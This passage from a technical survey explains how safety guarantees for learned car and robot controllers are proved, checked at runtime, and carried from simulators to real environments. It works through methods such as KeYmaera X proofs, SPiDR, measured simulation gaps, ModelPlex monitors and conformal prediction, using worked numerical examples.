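Theorem proving can give a guarantee for drives of any length without fixing the numbers in advance. Engineers describe the car as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with decisions at separate moments. They then construct a proof, and a program checks every step. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a car following another on a straight, single-lane road. In their model, the leading car may accelerate or brake at any time within set limits. The following car must react at least once every T seconds. If both cars brake at once, the following car is safe as long as

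$$x+\frac{v^2}{2b}+L \;<\; x_{\text{lead}}+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2B},$$

where x and v are its position and speed, b is the weakest braking it can rely on, B is the strongest braking available to the leading car, and L is the length of a car. The left side is where the following car stops, plus one car length, and the right side is where the leading car stops. A car that may not react at once needs more room. With a reaction time of one second at a constant 20 metres per second, the 25 metres in the braking example become 45.

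Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that follows the full version of this rule never causes the two cars to collide, for any values of the constants that satisfy the stated conditions. They then checked whether a trained network followed the rule. The network had performed flawlessly in its simulator, but after 3.6 hours the verifier returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network broke the rule. When they made the leading car brake hard and limited the following car's brakes to the weakest the specification allows, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Leading cars had rarely braked hard in training, so the network had never learned to allow for it.

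A second, smaller network, trained among cars that often made emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind braking cars. But verification found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind braking cars.

The work also exposed disagreements between the environment model and the simulator. In the specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The theorem didn't apply to that behaviour, so the researchers had to change the settings before training their own networks. The simulator was also wrong in 221 cases where the car crashed despite an emergency stop that should have been sufficient according to the proof. These crashes disappeared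 when the simulator calculated the motion in finer time steps.

### Finite models and unknown dynamics

Model checking works on systems with a finite number of states. Engineers sort the car's continuous states into groups, such as "close and fast", and give the probability of moving from each group to every other. A program then works backwards from the unsafe groups. To calculate the probability of reaching one within 100 steps, it takes the probability of reaching one within 99 steps from each possible next group, and averages these, weighted by how likely each group is to come next. The result might be that the car has at most a 1% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps. This is correct for the groups and probabilities supplied, so whether it holds for the real car depends mainly on how the engineers obtained them.

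Most of the methods described so far need equations for how the environment responds to an action. In 2023, *RAVE* proposed two approximations for cases where these equations are unknown and the policy chooses its actions partly at random. It reported experiments on three tasks.

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, instead build a finite model from recordings of earlier runs. They group similar states and estimate each transition's probability from how often it occurs. They acknowledge that a policy can pass verification on this model and still be unsafe, because the recordings may lack a critical transition. When a policy passes, their method therefore searches for failures by running it from states with a high estimated risk.

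Le and colleagues also hold that a violation in the finite model proves the policy unsafe. This is too strong, since grouping states can join the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another and create a path to danger that the policy never takes. Running the policy from the suspect state would show whether the violation is real. Engineers who use such a method don't need to know the equations, but they do need to make an assumption about the data. Le and colleagues' statistical guarantee for the whole procedure, for example, assumes that the finite model covers every state the policy can reach, which recordings alone can't establish.

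### Which guarantees survive a move to the target environment

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) define reality as matching a verified model if, for every state and every action that the verified controller permits, the actual next state is one that the model allows. The model can allow a range of next states instead of predicting one exactly. For example, a model in which the car brakes at anything between 4 and 8 m/s² matches both the dry road and the wet one, while a model in which it brakes at exactly 8 m/s² matches only the dry road.

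The table shows how changes between the proof and actual use affect three kinds of guarantee, assuming the network's weights and arithmetic stay the same.

| Change | Network alone: "it brakes for these inputs" | Closed loop: "the car never hits the obstacle" | Probability: "at most 1% of drives end in a collision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, such as a wet road | Still true, but braking may no longer be enough | Holds only if the model allows the new motion | Needs a new calculation |
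| Sensors, such as a radar that reads too far | Still true of the readings, but not of the real distances | Holds only if the errors stay within the assumed limits | Needs a new calculation |
| Starting states, such as a car that cuts in | Still true, but the inputs may fall outside the checked set | Holds only for starts that the proof covers | Holds only if the mix of starts is the same |
| Incomplete specification, such as no mention of passengers | Still true, but doesn't cover the missing harm | Still true, but doesn't cover the missing harm | Still true, but doesn't cover the missing harm |

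A proof about the network alone is the most likely to hold outside the simulator because it relies on few assumptions, but this also means it gives little information about harm. Suppose the proof shows that the network brakes whenever the radar reads 25 metres or less. If a faulty radar reports 30 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, the network can fail to brake without violating the proved property.

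Distribution shift alone can make a proved probability wrong. Suppose the collision risk is 0.1% per drive on dry roads and 5% on wet ones. If a tenth of drives are on wet roads, the overall risk is 0.59%. In a region where half of them are, the risk is 2.55%, so a guarantee of "at most 1%" is false there.

When engineers retrain a policy after deployment, its network's weights change and the earlier proof about the network no longer applies. Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that every update requires a new verification. Separating the rule from the network reduces this work, because the theorem about two cars applies to any controller that follows the rule. After retraining, engineers only have to repeat the check that the network follows it.

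An agent may still avoid accidents when a premise of its safety proof is false. Fulton and Platzer trained a simulated cruise controller that took only actions their proof allowed. It never crashed while the environment matched the model. They then violated the model by unexpectedly shifting the car's relative position in 5% of steps, and the controller crashed from fewer than 10 of about 20,000 starting positions. This is a good result, but it comes from testing, because the proof no longer applied.

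Engineers can protect a proof against changed dynamics by assuming a wider range of dynamics. If they assume the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it keeps 50 metres from the obstacle and is safe on both roads, but on a dry road this is twice the distance it needs. To cover ice that allows only 1 m/s², it would have to keep 200 metres. Krasowski warns that a loose specification can leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at a junction. To be useful, the assumed range therefore has to include the target environment without being much wider, which requires measuring how far the simulator and the target environment differ.

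## Extending a guarantee by bounding the gap between simulator and reality

If the car is safe on every road where it can brake at 4 m/s² or more, engineers only need to show that it can brake at least that hard on a given road. They don't need to know the road's exact grip. Most methods that extend a guarantee from a simulator to the target environment work this way. Engineers set a bound on the gap between the two, prove that the policy is safe in every environment within the bound, and then argue that the target environment is one of these.

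Engineers can do the first two steps entirely on a computer. The third needs data from the target environment, such as brake tests on the real road. Without that data, engineers would have to guess the bound, because a simulated drive has the same result whether the car will later drive on Calm Street or Nervous Street.

### The worst case over a set of environments

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities. A robust Markov decision process has a whole set 𝒫 of candidates, and the policy has to cope with the worst of them. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

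$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J^{p}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_C^{p}(\pi)\le \ell ,$$

where J^p and J_C^p are the expected reward and cost if the environment follows p. If the target environment is in 𝒫, its cost can't exceed the maximum over 𝒫, so the policy is safe there. Domain randomization gives no such assurance. A policy with collision rates of 0, 0 and 3 per thousand drives on three kinds of road meets a limit of 1 per thousand on average but breaks it on the third road.

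A program usually calculates the worst case by working backwards through the states and picking the most harmful transition for each state and action separately. This keeps the calculation manageable but allows implausible environments, such as a road that is icy exactly where ice would do the most damage. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the environment with the lowest reward may also not be the one with the highest cost. It says that robust methods usually require considerable changes to training software, which has limited the methods' use.

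Hu and colleagues analysed a related kind of training, which minimises the policy's largest shortfall, across a set of simulators, from the best policy for each one. Their bound on the performance lost in transfer to the real environment also grows with the complexity of the set. The theorem requires the set to contain the real environment, and a richer set is more likely to do so but gives a weaker guarantee. The theorem limits lost performance rather than harm, so it offers no protection if the best-performing policy is unsafe.

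### A penalty for disagreement among simulators

SPiDR keeps domain randomization but charges the policy extra wherever the simulator may be wrong. It starts from a relative of the simulation lemma:

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\bar J_C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,W(\pi).$$

Here J̄_C is the average cost over the randomized simulators, and W is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states in the situations the policy meets in simulation. This distance measures how far one would have to move the outcomes of one prediction to obtain the other. Unlike the measure in the simulation lemma, it is small when the error is small. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. With γ = 0.99 and L = 10 per metre, an average error of one millimetre per step adds about 1 to the bound on the cost, and an error of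 one centimetre adds about 10.

Engineers can't calculate W without real data, so SPiDR instead uses the variance between simulators' predictions. At each training step, several simulators with different physical values predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm then replaces the cost c with c + λv, where v is the variance of these predictions and λ is a weight. For the car, simulators with different tyre grip would make similar predictions for slow driving on a straight road but different ones for a sharp bend at speed. A policy that relied on one simulator's excessive grip in the bend would incur a cost there, even without a collision.

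Plain domain randomization can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. In a small example from the paper, an action leads to a rewarding but costly state with a probability of 51% in every simulator and 52% in reality, and the cost limit corresponds to exactly 51%. The trained policy takes this action because it earns the most reward that the limit allows in the simulators, and so it breaks the limit in reality. This happens however small the error is, because training pushes the policy right up to the limit.

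As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow walking commands while keeping its joints away from the ends of their range. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR's policies met the limit on both. On the race car they also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. The team ran five trials with the car and ten with the robot, which is enough to show a large difference in average cost but not to rule out rare accidents.

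SPiDR also met the limit in all six simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed between training and testing, while plain domain randomization met it in none. Simpler remedies didn't work as well. Widening the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomization safe in the simulated race car. Setting a stricter cost limit in simulation reduced the real car's cost, but even a limit of zero didn't reduce it enough.

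The guarantee depends on λ being large enough. The theorem that justifies using v also assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between reality and the mixture of all the randomized simulators is small. This divergence is infinite if something can happen in reality that cannot happen in any simulator. Nervous Street violates the assumption because real drivers there can swerve but simulated drivers never do. The simulators all predict the same reactions from other drivers, so v adds no warning.

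As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that if the initial λ is large enough, the first deployment is already safe and the real data serve only to improve performance. However, engineers have to judge what is large enough from what they know about the simulator's accuracy, which they have to learn from earlier comparisons with reality.

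### One number from paired runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap on hardware. They used a simple model that treats a robot as a point that moves forward and turns. Many times, they drove a real robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state one model step later with the model's prediction. They took the largest difference as the gap.

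For the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech, 600 comparisons gave a gap of 0.198 (a figure that combines position in metres and heading in radians). This many comparisons give 95% confidence that the gap stays within 0.198 on at least 99.5% of steps drawn in the same way. For a four-legged robot, 100 comparisons supported a bound of the same kind, with the same confidence, on at least 97% of steps.

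They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the model and tested controllers on simulated obstacle courses. Once a controller had a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, they ran it on the hardware. The controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. On their own, these runs show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, so most of the confidence comes from the model and the measured gap.

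That confidence is lower for a whole run than for a single step, because the gap is bounded one step at a time. If each step has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound and the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 steps of a run stay within it is only 37%. A step outside the bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer applies to that run. To extend the guarantee to 99% of 200-step runs by adding up the risks of the individual steps, the researchers would need about 60,000 comparisons instead of 600.

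Random disturbances are also milder than the worst disturbances of the same size because they mostly cancel out. A robot with a damaged wheel might drift slightly to the left at every step, with each drift staying within the bound. The simulated tests would almost never include such a steady drift, but a robust method would, since it considers every sequence of disturbances that the bound allows.

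An advantage of this approach is that the comparisons are short and harmless, whereas testing for collisions directly risks causing them. Engineers can also reuse the measured gap. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot without measuring it again. Reuse is sound as long as the new controller meets the same mix of situations as the comparisons did. A controller that often turns sharply close to obstacles may not meet the same mix. The same researchers also found, in other work on walking robots, that the gap changes from one real environment to another.

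### A bound for each state and action

A single bound on the gap between simulator and reality has to be large enough for the most difficult situation, so it makes the agent too cautious in easy ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead uses a function that can give a different bound for each state and action. A program then constructs a controller that reaches its target and avoids obstacles for every outcome within these bounds.

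In 2025, the same researchers published an earlier version of this method that assumed a deterministic simulator, in which the same command in the same state always has the same result. They later tested a controller of this kind for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator, which adds random variation to sensors and motors. From a single starting position, 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The proof allowed for a difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's result, but not for random variation in that result.

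The 2026 version bounds the difference between the model's prediction f and the average of the simulator's random outcome f̂:

$$\left|\,\mathbb E\big[\hat f(s,a)\big]-f(s,a)\,\right|\;\le\; g(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a .$$

The researchers repeated each simulated step 1,000 times to estimate the average. They fitted g to the measured differences, added margins for sampling error and for states between the measured ones, and built a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

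This success doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers only the average trajectory. If half the runs pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it. An average can also run safely down the middle of a corridor while individual runs hit the walls. Even without the theorem, the 1,000 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the collision rate from that starting position in Gazebo is below 0.3%. Sangeerth and colleagues say they aim to extend the guarantee from the average to the actual trajectory.

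They report a 95.95% guarantee for the average trajectory. But their proof limits the chance of error only for a single combination of state and command, and a trajectory passes through many. As with Akella and colleagues' single-step gap, the probability that the guarantee holds for a whole run can be much lower.

The experiment also did not test a physical robot. The gap function compares a mathematical model with Gazebo, which the researchers assume closely resembles reality. To extend the guarantee to a real TurtleBot, engineers would have to account for a second gap, between Gazebo and the robot, which the researchers leave to future work. The 44 collisions therefore show that a guarantee can fail even when it is transferred from one piece of software to another.

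### Covering every state

A gap function has to hold in every state, but engineers can measure the gap in only some of them. They bound it in the others with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap can change from one state to another. If the gap can change by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.02 units of a measured one, adding a margin of 0.002 to the measured gaps is enough.

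This requires many measurements. The TurtleBot has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Covering its states at the spacing that Sangeerth and colleagues report takes at least 4.9 million sample points. Repeating each of the 441 possible commands 1,000 times at every point takes more than two trillion simulated steps. They report collecting the data in 8.7 hours, so they must have used a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe, such as assuming that the gap is the same everywhere on the floor. A drone with 12 state variables would need a trillion sample points to cover just ten values of each variable. A real robot also has to visit the states one after another, whereas simulators can run in parallel.

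The guarantee also assumes a Lipschitz constant, which Sangeerth and colleagues consider a mild assumption because engineers can estimate the constant from data. But the steepest change in the data gives only a lower bound on the true constant, because a sudden change, such as the edge of a patch of ice, can fall between two measured points. Such changes are common in robotics, since the forces on a foot or a gripper jump on contact.

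Costs can also jump. A car that stops one millimetre before an obstacle has no collision cost, but one that needs another two millimetres to stop has the full cost. In a deterministic environment, no finite Lipschitz constant can bound this jump. SPiDR's theorem has the same difficulty, and the cost in its walking experiment jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold. Randomness in the environment or the policy can smooth out the expected cost. Engineers can instead use a cost that rises gradually as the car gets closer to the obstacle, but the guarantee is then about closeness, and they need a further argument to turn it into one about collisions.

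### Working out which environment the agent is in

In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train an agent to recognise the conditions it is operating in, much as an experienced driver notices within seconds that a road is slippery. During training in varied simulators, a neural network learns from recorded steps to summarise the environment in a few numbers, called the latent context. After deployment, the agent estimates these numbers from its own experience and adjusts its actions accordingly.

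If the policy would meet the cost limit with the correct context, then after N real steps its expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\ell+L\,e(N),$$

where e(N) is the expected error in the estimated context and L limits how fast the cost grows with that error. The error shrinks as real data accumulate, so the bound approaches the original limit. To make up for the extra term at the start, the agent pays more attention to the worst outcomes it predicts, and it gradually relaxes as its estimate improves. The expected cost stays within ℓ if this caution saves at least L·e(N).

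The guarantee that enough caution is available holds only once N exceeds some minimum, so it doesn't cover the first steps, when the agent knows least about the road. For those steps, Han and Feng rely on simulation measurements of L, e(N) and the savings from caution. They also assume that the real environment lies within the range of the randomized simulators and doesn't change.

The paper's "deployment" tests took place in simulators, with parameters partly outside the training ranges. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the method had an average cost of 8.86, compared with 11.20 for SPiDR and 35.92 for plain domain randomization. Without the adjustable caution, its cost was 10.12. In a driving task with a limit of 20, the costs were 16.80 for the method, 18.53 for SPiDR and 21.58 for plain domain randomization.

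SPiDR had stayed within the cost limit when its developers tested it on a version of the same navigation task, but Han and Feng varied the physical values much more widely in training. They argue that a wide range makes SPiDR's penalty too severe, and they observed agents that stopped completely to avoid further cost. SPiDR's results may therefore depend heavily on how well engineers choose the range.

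### Guarantees for a random environment

A delivery robot may work in thousands of buildings, and its makers may want a guarantee for a typical new building. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2023, offers one for robots that navigate indoors. The robot first trains in a simulator, and then in a more realistic "lab" stage, where a backup policy overrides dangerous actions. For the step to new environments, the method uses a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). A common form is

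$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}} ,$$

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. P is a probability distribution over policies that engineers fix before the lab stage, and Q is the distribution after it. R̂ is the failure rate in the N lab environments, and R is the rate to expect in new ones. The term KL(Q‖P) measures how much the lab stage changed the distribution. A large change increases the bound, because the policies may have adapted to peculiarities of the lab environments.

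With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL term of 10, an observed failure rate of 5% gives an upper bound of 14.3% on the failure rate in new environments. With 100 environments instead of 1,000, the bound is 33%. Unlike an ordinary test result, the bound remains valid when engineers train and evaluate the agent in the same environments.

The bound assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the lab environments. If the lab environments are simulated, the bound applies to real buildings only if those buildings are effectively drawn from the simulator's distribution, which lab data cannot show. The bound is also an average over buildings, so a robot could satisfy it and still fail every time in a building with glass doors.

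*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) also gives a guarantee for random situations, but makes the check part of training. A program trains a policy for a small region of starting states and tests it on random simulated runs. If a run breaks a safety rule, the program adds it to the training set and tries again. If none does, the program enlarges the region. At the end, engineers can be 99% confident that at most 1% of simulated runs from the region break a rule or fall short of a set performance level. About 460 runs without a failure are enough for this, but the confidence is lower if the program tested many policies before one passed.

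For a cart balancing a pole, the final region had 6.14 times the volume of one that the researchers had certified mathematically for a conventional controller. For a drone with 12 state variables, it had 224 times the volume. In both cases, the region was on average about 57% longer in each direction. The drone's ratio is larger because volume grows very quickly with the number of variables.

Curcio and colleagues don't bound the gap between simulator and reality, so their evidence for transfer comes from hardware tests. The learned policies controlled a real cart and a real drone, even in wind from a powerful fan. The mathematically certified controller failed on the drone in that wind, but this doesn't contradict its certificate, which was for a simplified linear model without wind. Both drone policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical check for the initial small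 region, but they failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Policies verified for larger regions transferred better, and the researchers suggest using the size of the region to judge whether a policy is ready. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for comparing policies, but the verification still covers only simulated runs.

### Differences that no parameter describes

If the target environment has an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as a twisting cable, it lies outside the set no matter how wide the ranges are. Measuring the gap on hardware partly solves this. The 0.198 that Akella and colleagues found includes every effect that occurred during their comparisons, including any that nobody had anticipated, but it leaves out effects that didn't occur, such as a nearly empty battery. Engineers can also add a general disturbance to the environment model, such as a push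 of up to 50 newtons from any direction. A policy that is safe under every such push is safe against wind, a twisted cable or a bump from a passer-by, as long as the force stays below the limit.

Training against known uncertainties may also help with unknown ones. In one of SPiDR's simulated tests, the race car's training simulator didn't model the forces between tyre and ground, but the test simulator did. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. A likely reason is that driving fast and turning sharply make many kinds of error worse, so a penalty for one kind also discourages behaviour that is risky for other reasons. Such a penalty wouldn't help on Nervous Street, where the dangerous behaviour is a slow sideways drift that is harmless in every simulator.

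A wider bound covers more of these differences, but if it is too wide, no useful policy meets the limit in every environment it covers. SPiDR's guarantee assumes that the bound is not that wide. If it is, according to As and colleagues, engineers have to improve the simulator or let the agent learn cautiously in the real environment. Finding this out before deployment is useful because it shows that the simulator is too inaccurate for the task.

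Even a well-measured gap can become inaccurate, because the target environment can change after the measurements. For example, tyres wear, and a dry road can freeze overnight. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for sudden changes, such as a shift from dry to icy pavement, because their agent would otherwise keep relying on what it had learned about the dry road.

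## Monitors that check during operation whether the proof still applies

If a road freezes overnight, a car may no longer move as its safety proof assumes. Engineers can install a program that checks for this by comparing the car's actual motion with the assumed motion many times a second. Because every environment model deviates from the real world, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for turning a proved model into a monitor that detects when the deviation means the proof may no longer apply.

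### From a proof to a monitor

Consider a car on a straight line with position p and speed v. At each decision it either accelerates at a fixed rate A or coasts, and then it moves for some time. The theorem to prove is that a car that starts with a speed of zero or more never rolls backwards:

$$v\ge 0\wedge A>0\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*]\;v\ge 0 .$$

Here "ctrl" is the decision, "plant" is the motion that follows, the star allows any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

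ModelPlex derives a formula for whether two recorded states could be the start and end of one round of this loop. It replaces the choice between actions with an "or" and the equations of motion with their solutions, until the formula contains only arithmetic. The theorem prover KeYmaera X also proves that the formula is correct.

The method yields two formulas. The controller monitor checks a decision before the car carries it out. With a plus sign for values after the decision, it is

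$$p^+=p\;\wedge\; v^+=v\;\wedge\;(a^+=A\,\vee\, a^+=0).$$

The decision may set the acceleration a to A or to zero, and it may not change the position or the speed. The model monitor runs after the car has moved for t seconds:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big(t\ge 0\wedge a=A\wedge v^+=v+At\wedge p^+=p+vt+\tfrac12At^2\big)\\
\vee\;&\big(t\ge 0\wedge a=0\wedge v^+=v\wedge p^+=p+vt\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose A is 2 m/s² and the car accelerates from 10 metres per second for half a second. According to the model, it should then be travelling at 11 metres per second and 5.25 metres further on. If the sensors show 10.6 metres per second, perhaps because the wheels are spinning, the formula is false.

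The monitor only needs to check one round at a time. If the model allows every observed round, the whole drive is a run of the model, and the theorem covers all such runs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes this reduction to single rounds as the basis of the method.

With exact equations, the monitor would reject almost every step, because no sensor is exact and no engine delivers precisely 2 m/s². A practical model allows a range, such as an acceleration between 1.5 and 2 m/s², so a speed between 10.75 and 11 metres per second passes. But engineers then have to prove the theorem for the whole range. ModelPlex sometimes simplifies a formula into one that is stricter than the model. The monitor may then raise a false alarm, but a pass still guarantees that the step fits the model.

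*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with Simplex, an older design that watches an unverified controller. ModelPlex monitors are proved correct, and they check the behaviour of the surroundings as well as the controller's decisions. Engineers need both checks because the failures call for different remedies. If the controller monitor's check fails, the policy has chosen a bad action, and there is still time to substitute another (see the section on shields and backup controllers). If the model monitor's check fails, the surroundings have already behaved in a way the proof doesn't cover.

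### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer built the two monitors into a learning algorithm that they call Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It applies the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If they don't fit, the agent may choose any action at all.
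4. The agent carries out the action, observes the result and learns from it.

By the accompanying theorem, the agent never enters an unsafe state if the model has a valid safety proof, the agent starts in a state the proof covers, and the environment always behaves as the model allows. This guarantee also holds during learning, so the agent could in principle learn on a real road. It applies to any learning method but requires that the agent can observe the whole state.

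On a real road, nobody knows in advance that the environment will always fit the model. If the model monitor has passed every step so far, engineers can conclude only that every state so far was safe. The environment may still stop fitting the model at the next step.

Fulton and Platzer's simulated cruise controller, described earlier, used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward to expect from each action in each situation. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions from which a safe policy existed. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

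| Agent and environment | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, model correct | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, model correct | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, random position shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, random position shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, but the agent still performed poorly, falling too far behind in 96% of cases. Braking too often is safe under the model, so the agent had to learn from the reward to brake less. The unmonitored learner is also a weak comparison because it hardly improved between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

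Fulton and Platzer let the agent take any action after a failed check. They argue that the list of safe actions comes from a model that has just proved wrong, so the agent has no justification for keeping to it. This is hard to defend on a real car, where the trained policy may be in conditions it has never met. A model that is wrong about one thing can still be right about others. On a wet road, a car brakes less well than the model predicts, but accelerating towards an obstacle is still a bad idea.

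Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that rewards the agent for returning to states where the model fits. With position shifts in half of all steps, the agent crashed from 34 starting positions instead of 41. With shifts in 5% of steps, it crashed from two instead of three. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that the reward reduces crashes.

If a monitor fails and then passes again, the later pass doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose an unexplained jump puts the car two metres closer to the one ahead, and both cars then move normally. The model monitor passes the next step because the motion fits the model, but the car may already be too close to stop. To rely on the theorem again, engineers must also check that the current state meets the proof's starting conditions.

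### Keeping several models

Starting with more than one model can make the guarantee less fragile. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the agent a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model in the set. The algorithm removes any model that an observation contradicts.

Suppose the set contains three roads, on which the car can brake at up to 1, 4 or 8 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the car must at first keep the 200 metres it would need to stop on the icy 1 m/s² road. If it slows down at 3 m/s² when the driver touches the brakes, that rules out the icy road, and 50 metres is enough. To rule out the 4 m/s² road as well, the car has to slow down at more than 4 m/s² at some point. An "active" version of the algorithm chooses safe actions that distinguish between the remaining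 models.

The safety theorem requires one of the models in the initial set to be true. A true model fits every observation, so the algorithm never removes it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under the true model, even though the agent may never learn which model that is.

Engineers can produce the set of models by modifying an existing model and its proof together. For example, they can add a disturbance to the equations of motion or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and adjust the controller to match. They can also fit simple equations to recordings of earlier runs and generate a proof for those equations.

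In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new algorithm had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. The new algorithm also earned more reward. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could introduce errors in a real product, but they point to software that can do the translation and prove it correct.

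If none of the models is true, the theorem does not guarantee safety, and the agent can fail in two ways. It may keep relying on its list of safe actions because no observation has contradicted a false model yet. Or observations may rule out every model. The basic algorithm as published allows any action that is safe under all remaining models, so when none remain, it allows every action. Engineers would have to add a rule for this case, such as stopping or handing control to a backup.

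Removing models permanently causes a similar problem when conditions change. A car that has ruled out ice in the valley no longer allows for it on a frozen bridge. The theorem covers this drive only if the set includes a model in which grip can change along the way. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each new subtask, for instance when a car leaves a junction and approaches a pedestrian crossing. This helps only if conditions change at those points.

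### Predicting a violation before it happens

Monitors can also predict harm directly, which requires a precise safety rule. Researchers often write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for properties that involve time, such as "for the next five seconds, the car always keeps at least 2 metres from the vehicle ahead". The notation also gives each run a margin. If the smallest distance during those five seconds is 5 metres, the margin is 3 metres. A negative margin means the car has broken the rule.

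A neural network can predict the next five seconds from what has happened so far, but its prediction may be too optimistic. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how much to subtract. Engineers take recorded drives that they did not use to train the predictor, and for each they calculate a score:

$$R=\text{predicted margin}-\text{actual margin}.$$

With K recorded drives and a permitted failure rate of δ, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 drives and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 1.2 metres and the predictor forecasts a margin of 3 metres for the current drive, the actual margin is at least 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

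If the new drive comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded score. This holds for any predictor, but a bad one has large scores, which make the bound too low to be useful.

The 95% is an average over drives, so it could be 97% in dry weather and 80% in rain. It also applies only to one prediction, made at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that predicts every second has many chances to be wrong during a drive, so the probability that all its bounds hold can be much lower.

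### Allowing for a shift between simulator and road

If the recorded drives come from a simulator, a new drive on a real road doesn't come from the same distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a limit ε on the difference between the two distributions. One measure it uses is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If ε is 0.03, an event with a probability of 98% in the simulator has a probability of at least 95% in reality. So to get 95% on the road, engineers calibrate at 98% in the simulator.

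They also need a small correction for the limited number of recorded drives. The exact level is

$$\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)(1-\delta+\varepsilon),$$

which is 98.098% for K = 1,000, so engineers use the 981st smallest score instead of the 980th. The level can't exceed 100%, and this sets a minimum number of drives:

| Largest shift ε | Level before correction, for 95% on the road | Fewest recorded drives |
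|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | No finite bound | No number is enough |

With a shift of 0.06, engineers would have to calibrate at 101%, which is impossible. No other calculation can avoid this problem, because a shift of that size allows 6% of real drives to be of a kind that almost never occurs in the simulator, such as drives on which other cars swerve as they do on Nervous Street. The prediction can be wrong by any amount on those drives, so engineers can rely on a bound from simulated data for at most 94% of real drives.

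Stricter safety targets require a much closer match. A 99.9% guarantee, for example, requires a shift below 0.001. The method is therefore better suited to warning of common failures than to certifying that failures are rare.

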